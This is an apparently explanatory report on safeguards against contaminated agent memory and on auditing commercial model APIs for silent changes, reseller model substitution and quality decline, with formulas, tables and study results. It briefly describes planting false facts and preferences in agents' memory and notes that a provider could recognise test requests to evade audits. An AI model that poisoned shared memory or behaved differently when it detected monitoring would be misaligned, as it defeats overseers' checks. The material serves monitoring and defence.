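The simplest safeguard is to limit who can write to an agent's memory, instructions and code. Operators can apply the same write restrictions and second reviews to agents as to employees. At Keeper, such a review might have brought the extended restriction to the team lead before it reached the product. Wang tested an extreme version by switching off the mechanism that links a tool's name to its code. Contamination fell to zero, from 95% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 45% for Llama 3.1 8B when only that mechanism was on. But switching it off also removed the way Wang introduced the contamination, so the zero is partly a result of the experiment's design. Limits strict enough to stop an agent from updating its memory also stop it from learning from its work.

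Provenance means recording which agent wrote each entry, when, and from what source. In the contract example, the second entry would then point to the first and the first to the contract, so a reader could see that there was only one source and check it. Lam and colleagues propose a framework that checks new entries for consistency before an agent can store them, but it is only a design. The results of Dabas and colleagues suggest that provenance will help people find errors more than it helps models ignore them, since the models misapplied preferences even when the text stated where those preferences came from. Warnings in the prompt and filters for irrelevant memories did not fully solve that problem either.

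Lam and colleagues also suggest letting old entries fade. An entry's weight would be

$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right],$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since an agent last retrieved the entry successfully, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set the speed and shape of the decline. The system drops or archives entries whose weight falls below a threshold. This removes entries that nobody uses, which is not the same as removing false ones. If agents look up the wrong notice period every day, $\Delta\tau$ stays near zero and the entry keeps almost its full weight.

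Checks at each handover can work without reference answers, but less well than with them. Wang used a separate model call, with no access to the contaminated conversation, to review each answer. Across eight models, this reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. The rate fell from 70% to 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but only from 75% to 50% for DeepSeek-V3, with about 20 trials behind each rate. Asking a model to review its answer within the same conversation was much less reliable. It reduced contamination by 45% in the best case and increased it by 14% on Claude Sonnet 4. A separate review is therefore worth the extra call, though it catches false facts better than planted preferences, which are the kind of contamination that persists.

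Simple keyword checks can flag correct answers as wrong. For example, a search for the word "Lyon" will flag an answer that correctly says the capital of France is not Lyon. In Wang's comparison of keyword checks with a language model acting as judge, the keyword checks had a false-positive rate of 83% on factual cases.

Tallam's experiment shows that rollback has to cover memory as well as prompts. An operator can save both together at regular intervals and restore both to the same date. Restoring them also discards everything useful the agent has learned since that date. If each memory entry records where it came from, the operator can instead delete only the faulty entry and those that depend on it. Acting quickly gives agents less time to build on the error. Tallam recommends basing the frequency of reviews on the deepest part of the system that can change, such as memory or weights,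 rather than on the prompt, which is the easiest part to inspect.

Even a full reset may not remove all the drift in an agent's behaviour. In a small test by Wang, with nine trials per method, a hard reset reduced the drift by 33%, and the best combination of methods reduced it by 47%.

An operator can also restore only what it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation runs from those in which several organisations' agents interact under shared rules or on the open internet. A company that runs every agent can search their memories for the wrong notice period. But once the supplier's agent has stored the figure from the letter, the company can only ask the supplier to correct it.

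## Detecting from outside that a model service has changed

A company that rents a model service can see only its replies. To check whether the service still behaves as it did last month, a developer can send last month's prompts again and compare the new answers with the old ones.

Identical requests can get different replies even when the service hasn't changed. The service normally draws each token at random, and even at a temperature of zero the result can depend on which other requests the server is processing. A reply that differs from last month's therefore doesn't show a change, and the developer has to check whether replies from different months differ more than replies from the same month do.

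Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Let $P$ be the distribution from which the service drew its replies last month and $Q$ the distribution from which it draws them now. The developer has a sample from each and tests

$$H_0: P = Q \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: P \neq Q.$$

The test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a real change. A good test has high power, raises few false alarms and is cheap enough to run all year.

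### Log probability tracking

A sampled token shows what the service drew, but not how likely the alternatives were. Some services will also return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on these numbers. They fluctuate too. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, each token's log probability varied around a steady average. The method therefore compares averages:

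1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, with log probabilities.
2. Collect $N$ responses from before the suspected change and $N$ from after it.
3. List every token that appears in any response. If a response leaves out a token on the list, give that token the lowest log probability in the response, since its true value can't be higher.
4. For each token $i$, average the log probabilities before the change, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and after it, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
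5. Calculate the mean absolute difference over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

6. Use a permutation test to judge whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce.

Here is an example with three tokens and invented numbers:

| Token | Mean before | Mean after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.40 | −0.46 | 0.06 |
| "Hello" | −1.60 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
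| "You" | −2.30 | −2.39 | 0.09 |

This gives $S = (0.06 + 0.15 + 0.09)/3 = 0.10$. The largest shift raises the probability of "Hello" from about 20% to about 23%.

Whether 0.10 is a large difference depends on how much $S$ varies by chance. The permutation test repeatedly pools all $2N$ responses, splits them at random into two groups of $N$, and recalculates $S$. If the service hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are interchangeable, so the real $S$ should look like the shuffled ones. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a value of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the developer can conclude that the service has changed. If 300 do, there is no good evidence of a change.

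The test needs enough responses to shuffle. With three on each side, there are only 20 ways to divide them into two equal groups, and swapping the groups leaves $S$ the same, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With ten on each side, there are 184,756 ways, so the p-value can be much smaller.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some on as little as one conversation, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They also mixed the test prompts with other traffic to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server. The AUC in the table is the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

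| Method | What it sends | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One letter, for a one-token reply | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice test | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, for replies of 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume one round of sampling an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. A round of log probability tracking is a single request, so at that rate the method needs ten hours of data before a change and ten hours after it to run the benchmark's test. Log probability tracking costs less than the multiple-choice test by a factor of more than 2,000, but its lead in accuracy is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for log probability tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the multiple-choice test).

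Log probabilities help because fine-tuning or pruning usually shifts nearly every probability slightly, and such a shift only rarely changes which token is sampled. When the researchers deleted weights, tracking log probabilities reliably detected the loss of about one weight in a thousand. For reliable detection, the multiple-choice test required the loss of one weight in 16, and Model Equality Testing required the loss of half.

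None of the methods did well at detecting small changes made with LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. After one training step, LoRA had changed one test model's weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

### Four months of hourly checks

Because the requests are so cheap, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. But with a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, hourly testing would set off about 438 alarms a year for an endpoint that never changed.

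The researchers therefore used a much stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 responses with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means the typical token became about 2.7 times more or less probable. Under this rule, the field study could catch only large shifts, although the method can detect much smaller ones.

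It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, and all but three affected open-weight models. The endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three changes in about 11 years of combined tracking, none of them at OpenAI. The other seven providers had 34 in about 31 years, roughly four times the rate. Hosts of open-weight models compete to serve the same weights cheaply, which may give them more reason to keep adjusting their serving stacks.

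Some of these changes were probably harmless. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial update to the tokenizer.

No provider has confirmed any of the changes. In June and July 2025 the researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

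### Model Equality Testing

Many services return only text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how to run a two-sample test on the text alone. The test can compare a service's current outputs with its outputs from an earlier date, or with those from a copy of the model that the tester trusts.

The test needs a way to measure the distance between two piles of text. For two replies to the same prompt, let $k(y, y')$ be the share of positions at which they have the same token. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

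$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}\,[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}\,[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\ y' \sim Q}\,[k(y,y')].$$

Suppose two of last month's replies agree at 40% of positions on average, and so do two of this month's, but a reply from last month and one from this month agree at only 28%. The distance is then $0.40 + 0.40 - 2 \times 0.28 = 0.24$. If the service hadn't changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. A permutation test again shows how large a distance could arise by chance.

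This measure can miss a difference entirely. If one service answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, they never give the same reply. Yet the distance between them is zero, because "yes" and "no" are equally common at each position in both services. Gao and colleagues also tried measures that can in principle detect any difference, but these did worse with small samples because long replies rarely match exactly.

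With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models and models that put a hidden watermark in their text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75% for some closely related models.

In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The endpoints of Together AI, Azure and Deepinfra passed every test. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses. Each audit cost less than $1.

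The test did poorly on the 290 altered models mainly because most of the alterations were far smaller than the changes it was designed to detect. It samples text at a temperature of 1, where chance variation easily hides a small change.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect small changes from text at a much lower cost. Their method, B3IT, uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token of the reply. If the model gives the two tokens scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, and no other token matters, the first has a probability of

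$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. With a perfect tie, $p_1$ is 50% at any temperature. Now suppose that an update raises $z_1$ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, $p_1$ rises to 50.2%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough.

Exact ties between the most likely next tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and batching make near-ties behave like ties. To find prompts that produce them, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then collects 50 reference replies to each of five such prompts, and later checks the service by sending each prompt three more times.

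One prompt would not be enough for such a small check. If a service still chooses between two tokens at random, three replies to the same prompt will all agree a quarter of the time. All five prompts will each get three matching replies by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

In the laboratory, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the best competing text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61.

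The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could match one of these to a public announcement by Together AI on January 29, 2026, that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. This match is better evidence than the earlier field study produced, because the provider documented the change.

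B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. In a search of 131 inexpensive endpoints, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78%. Some reasoning models produced them only if the tester paid for extra reasoning tokens, and two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning, so the tester could not see the first token. Prompts that suit one model are little help with another, so the tester has to search again after the model changes.

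### Is this the model the customer paid for?

Customers who buy through a reseller also need to know whether they are getting the advertised model. They can use the same kind of test, with $P$ now taken from the developer's official service or from published weights. But a reseller may substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. If it does so for a share $\epsilon$ of them, and the substitute's replies follow the distribution $R$, the customer receives

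$$Q = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R.$$

An honest reseller may also add a system prompt or use a different temperature. Model Equality Testing correctly detects such differences, but a customer who wants to catch fraud would count them as false alarms.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these false alarms by testing a model's recall of obscure facts. It uses facts that are harder than the length of the Rhine, which most models get right, but easier than the length of a tiny stream, which no model reliably gets right. For these facts, a model gives the same number every time, even if it is wrong. If the official model always gives a river's length as 84 kilometres and the reseller's copy gives 61, that is evidence against the reseller, whatever the true length.

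KBF has the official model propose such questions, keeps those it answers consistently, and measures how often it still contradicts its earlier answers. Suppose that rate is at most 5%, and the reseller's copy disagrees on 20 of 200 questions. A faithful copy would disagree on at least that many only about 0.3% of the time.

Across 16 commercial models, KBF detected all 155 cases in which the advertised model was replaced with one that was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 44 tests of endpoints serving the advertised model, although with so few tests the true rate could be as high as 7%. Role prompts, higher temperatures and retrieved documents caused no false alarms either. One audit cost at most $0.24 for the original 16 models and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra. Preparing the questions cost a little over $1 more per flagship model.

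Partial substitution is harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF caught the fraud 95% of the time only once the reseller replaced 15% to 34% of requests with a budget model, or 22% to 55% with a model of similar quality.

IRIS, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, introduced, asks the service for random numbers and strings. Language models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. A classifier learns these habits from samples of known models and then looks for replies that the advertised model would hardly ever give. If the substitute gives such a reply with probability $q$, and the advertised model almost never does, the number of requests needed to catch it with probability $1-\delta$ is

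$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}.$$

If a substitute model handles 10% of requests and can be recognized from half of its responses, a tester needs about 60 requests for a 95% chance of detecting it. IRIS estimates these rates from known models beforehand, so the tester knows how many requests an audit will need.

The researchers tested IRIS on 272 pairs of an advertised model and a possible substitute. Each audit used 80 requests, and the substitute answered 30% of them. For 218 of the pairs, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. It also estimated the share of substituted requests to within about 4 percentage points. The researchers excluded the other 54 pairs from this result because the two models were too similar, often members of the same family, or because the advertised model's responses had no distinctive patterns.

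IRIS also reacts to differences other than substitutions. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that all served the same open-weight model, probably because of differences in quantisation and software. When Fang and colleagues tested it on 16 endpoints that served the model they claimed to, it raised four false alarms.

*API-TAIL* requires the weights of the advertised model, which rules out closed models such as Claude or GPT-6. The tester runs those weights on each reply and calculates how surprising the text is:

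$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is minus the log probability of the token at position $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that quantity if the model itself had chosen the token. An honest provider's unusual settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first finds the temperature that brings their average closest to zero. A substitute leaves individual replies that remain surprising at any temperature. The method counts those with $z$ above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than about five to eight in 200 replies.

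The method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints for two models. When a substitute model handled 10% of the requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16, not counting a few minutes of GPU time. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long replies, the method detected that release at most 7% of the time, even when it handled a quarter of 400 requests.

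Each of these papers compares its method with some of its rivals and finds its own the best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### What audits of resellers found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 in regions where the official services are not available. They identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. At three of them, they tested eight models each with a tool called LLMmap, which compares a service's answers to fixed questions with those of known models. The table shows which model each reseller's answers most resembled:

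| Advertised model | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | GPT-5 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
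| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) resembled the wrong model. Some of these results look like fraud, such as a small open-weight model in place of GPT-5. But four endpoints resembled a newer or larger model than the one advertised, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. Those cases may be due to LLMmap errors or careless routing. In the researchers' own controlled test, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples, but Fang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged five of 16 honest endpoints. The true number of substitutions could therefore be well below 11.

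Zhang and colleagues found the largest loss of accuracy on endpoints that LLMmap identified as the right model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service but about 37% through each of the three resellers. They could not establish the cause. Conversely, Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent substitute for GPT-4o-mini, came within 2 points of the real model on difficult science questions, though it scored only 3.3% on a mathematics competition, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

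Fang and colleagues used KBF to check 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, two of which were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were labelled as Claude models. Cheaper endpoints seemed more likely to be flagged. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them but the more expensive version on only one. Selling a cheaper model as Claude would explain this pattern, but the audit can't prove that resellers did so.

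### What these tests leave open

The cheapest and most sensitive method requires log probabilities, which only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded through the gateway OpenRouter returned. Providers can also make the method more expensive, deliberately or not. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider could also learn to recognise test requests and treat them differently, especially if the tester always sends the letter "x".

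Faults that affect few requests, such as Anthropic's routing error in its first weeks, are also easy to miss, because few or none of the 24 responses in a window would be bad and averaging would dilute the effect of any that were.

Testing a model's endpoint also does not detect changes in a product built on it. A test of Claude's API in spring 2026, for example, would have missed the three changes that made Claude Code worse.

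An alarm does not mean that quality has fallen, partly because a service can also change for the better, for example when the provider fixes a bug. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six outside providers of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service by sending each of 12 prompts 50 times. All six differed from the official service, but the size of the difference had almost no relation to accuracy on the GPQA science questions. In the Llama audit, Gao and colleagues found a moderate relation on programming tasks, where the size of the difference explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy.

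In long tasks, occasional large deviations from the official model might matter more than the average difference. Wu and colleagues found the largest such deviations at the provider DigitalOcean. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for coding agents, was 82.6% on the quarter of tasks that required the least work from the model and 13.6% on the quarter that required the most. This is weak evidence, because longer tasks are usually harder for any provider, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the others did not grow steadily with task length.

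An alarm also doesn't show which part of the system changed. New weights, a different GPU, stronger quantisation and an added system prompt can all move the same probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues did not try to distinguish these causes, reasoning that any of them can break an application. They suggest running a cheap test continuously and starting a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm. The alarm gives the investigator an approximate date for the change, which most users who complain about worse answers can't supply.

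## Measuring whether quality has fallen

To find out whether a changed service has got better or worse, testers have to score comparable answers from different dates. They usually use a fixed panel, a set of tasks with known solutions that they run repeatedly with the same prompts, settings and grading rules. Because the tasks stay the same, a drop in the score can't be due to harder tasks.

The tester's own equipment can still change. For example, an updated grading program may reject answers it used to accept. To detect such changes, the tester can run the same panel on a control model on the same days. A good control is an open-weight model on the tester's own server, where nobody else can alter it. If the commercial model's score falls by 4 points and the control's falls by 3, most of the decline probably comes from the test equipment.

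The tester also has to check which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes this problem in outside tests of Claude Fable 5. When safety classifiers flagged a prompt, Claude Code sent it to the older Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log event, so testers who read only the answers attributed Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the tester had set up a fallback. So a panel's score can fall when the classifiers become stricter, even if the model hasn't changed.

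### Why small declines are hard to see

Suppose that a panel has 78 questions and the model has a 70% chance of getting each one right. The standard error of one day's score, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{78}} \approx 0.052,$$

or about 5 points. The score will usually land between 60% and 80%, so a drop from 74% on Monday to 66% on Tuesday means very little.

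To tell 70% from 67%, the tester needs far more answers. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the decline, the number of independent answers in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.67 \times 0.33)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}800.$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the detection rate. Collecting that many answers with a panel of 78 questions would take about seven weeks before the change and another seven after it. Detecting a 1-point decline would require about 33,000 answers per period.

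People often conclude that a model has become worse based on little evidence. In April 2026, a widely shared comparison of scores on the BridgeBench test seemed to show that Claude Opus 4.6 had declined sharply. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, objected that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30, VentureBeat reports. On the tasks that both runs included, he saw only limited differences, according to Techzine.

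### Pairing, pooling and running totals

Some of the variation in a set of answers comes from the questions, because some are harder than others. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of getting question $i$ right and $\bar p$ is the average, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{mean}\,[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,] + \text{Var}(p_i).$$

The first term on the right comes from chance in answering each question, and the second comes from differences in difficulty between questions. Both terms affect a tester who draws new questions each time. Comparing each question with its own earlier results, which statisticians call pairing, removes the second term. If half the questions have a 90% chance of success and the other half 50%, pairing cuts the required number of answers from about 3,800 to about 3,000. The reduction is larger when the questions differ more in difficulty.

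Averaging ten daily scores also reduces the standard error, from 5.2 points to about 1.6. However, repeating the same 78 questions gives better information only about those questions, and averaging can hide a short fault. Developer Simon Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's notice of a fault in August 2025 that lasted 56.5 hours. If such a fault lowered scores by 10 points while it lasted, a ten-day average would fall by only about 2.4 points.

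A cumulative-sum chart, which factories have long used to monitor production, avoids the need to choose a window in advance. It keeps a running total of how far the scores have fallen short of the baseline:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \mu - x_t - k).$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's score, $\mu$ is the baseline and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a limit $h$. For a baseline of 70 and a daily standard error of 5.2, reasonable choices are $k = 2.6$ and $h = 26$. Scores of 66, 64, 69 and 62 would bring $S_t$ to 1.4, 4.8, 3.2 and 8.6. None of these scores looks alarming by itself, but $S_t$ will keep rising if the scores stay low.

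With these settings, a lasting fall of 5 points triggers the alarm after about 11 days on average, and a fall of 3 points after about four weeks. If quality stays the same, false alarms come about once every two and a half years. These figures assume the tester knows the true baseline. Chance could easily make a baseline from the first ten days 2 points too high, and false alarms would then come about every nine weeks.

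### LiveNerf

LiveNerf, a public project by a developer writing as NinjaHawk, applies a fixed panel to Claude Opus 5.5. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes the design and the first month's results. Data collection began on September 24, 2026, about two and a half days after the model's release, so the project can't detect earlier changes.

NinjaHawk first screened 2,336 questions from public tests of science, general knowledge and mathematics by running Opus 5.5 on each one four times. The model got about 93% right on the first attempt, and it got about 97% either right every time or wrong every time. Such questions are nearly useless for detecting a small decline, because a model with a 99.9% chance of solving a problem can get noticeably worse and still solve it almost every time. NinjaHawk therefore kept 78 questions that the model got right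 only some of the time. LiveNerf runs them every day, along with 12 control questions, through one fixed release of Claude Code.

The baseline from the first ten days was 58.4%. The table compares later results with this baseline and includes three tests in which NinjaHawk changed the effort or the model to see whether the panel would detect the change. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

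| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Days 11–20 against days 1–10 | +0.7 ± 1.8 | +3% |
| Days 21–30 against days 1–10 | −1.5 ± 1.8 | +1% |
| Medium effort against high | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Low effort against high | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Opus 5 against Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | about −23% |

NinjaHawk had set the threshold for a decline in advance, and neither later window met it. By October 27, NinjaHawk had extended the project from 30 days to 45 and had collected 34 consecutive days of data.

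Pairing seems to have made LiveNerf's comparison considerably more precise. If LiveNerf asks each question once a day, 780 independent answers per window would give a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference between two windows, compared with the 1.8 it reports. Even so, NinjaHawk puts the smallest decline that the panel can reliably detect at about 6.6 points per window. With a standard error of 1.8 and a 99% confidence threshold, the panel would detect a 3-point decline less than one time in five.

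But a 3-point fall on this panel would mean a much smaller fall on ordinary questions, because NinjaHawk selected the roughly 3% of questions that the model was least sure of. If accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, even a 6.6-point fall on the panel would lower accuracy on the original 2,336 questions by only about 0.2 points. LiveNerf's results are good evidence that Opus 5.5 did not become much worse at short exam questions during its first month.

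Accuracy on a small sample reveals little, even about the deliberate changes. None of the three accuracy differences met a 99% threshold, and the panel could not reliably distinguish Opus 5.5 from its predecessor. On other work the two models seem easy to tell apart. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a Deloitte Consulting executive who said that Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort caught 72% of known bugs in code reviews, against 56% for Opus 5 at high effort. That is a customer's testimonial, but it suggests that a panel of code reviews might have detected the swap.

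The number of output tokens changed much more clearly than accuracy did. If a provider quietly lowered reasoning effort, the change would probably show up first in token counts. Token counts are less useful for identifying what changed, because the same change can raise them on one task and lower them on another. Opus 5 used fewer tokens than Opus 5.5 on the panel, but in a test that Help Net Security describes, Opus 5 used 2.5 times as many as Opus 5.5 to audit and repair a large body of code.

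The questions have faults too. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 of them, including two that the project later excluded, and found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions. Selecting questions with mixed results tends to pick out faulty ones, since a model may well alternate between the correct answer and the one in a faulty key. A better model can score lower on those questions. NinjaHawk documented the faults but left the panel unchanged, because removing questions partway through would have allowed the tester to influence the result.

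Because its settings are fixed, LiveNerf also can't detect changes to defaults. If Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code again, as it did in March 2026, LiveNerf would keep requesting the old level and its score would stay the same. It would probably also have missed the other two faults of that spring, since one came with a new release of the program and the other appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. A second panel that always used the newest release with its default settings could catch some of these faults. Running both panels would also help locate the cause of a decline, since a drop in only the second would suggest that the problem was in the product around the model.

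### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A fixed panel can also measure the wrong thing precisely. The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. It first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests when submitted unedited had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

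Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers in the first test were prime. A model that cannot recognise a prime would score 100% on such a test if it always answered "yes" and zero if it always answered "no". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In its written work, the March version listed the possible divisors but did not divide by them.

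The code test had a similar problem. The June version put its programs inside formatting marks that display code neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and tested the programs again. They also added composite numbers to the first test. The table includes another of their tasks, counting the "happy" numbers in a range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.

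| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Prime and composite numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs as submitted | 52% | 10% |
| Programs with the extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Happy numbers, with a request to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, without that request | 27.0% | 32.0% |

When the scoring ignored formatting, the newer model wrote better programs than the old one. The results on happy numbers suggest that it did worse in mathematics because it had largely stopped benefiting from requests to reason step by step. Without such a request, the June version did slightly better than the March version. On the prime-number questions, the average reply shrank from 821 characters in March to about four in June.

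Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability. They were right to distinguish the two, but their claim that all the versions were equally bad at recognising primes goes too far. If the larger test was half primes, the March version must have got about 70% of the composites right. Given the same prompt, the June version scored 51.1% overall, which is close to guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor probably got a different result because they had excluded the easy composites, those with a factor below 30.

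They also acknowledge that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have found most of it broken in June, until someone added a line to strip the formatting. In one question-answering agent, a change in behaviour helped instead. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the March version had ignored the answer format the surrounding program expected.

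A panel can distinguish these cases by scoring form and content separately and by including questions with different correct answers. It should also report results for each kind of task. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

Chen and colleagues measured how much a model's answers vary between repeated runs, which many later trackers omit. They gave an opinion survey to each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The March version's answers changed on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Answers differed between the two versions on 27% of questions, which is far too many to be chance.

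### What 6,852 coding sessions recorded

Most users have no fixed panel, but programs such as Claude Code keep logs of past sessions. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of AMD published an analysis of 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1, which contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the same figures and includes a note that Claude produced the text from benvanik's own data. The data therefore seem to come from one engineer's work, although according to TechRadar, Laurenzo said that every senior engineer on the team had had similar experiences.

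| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

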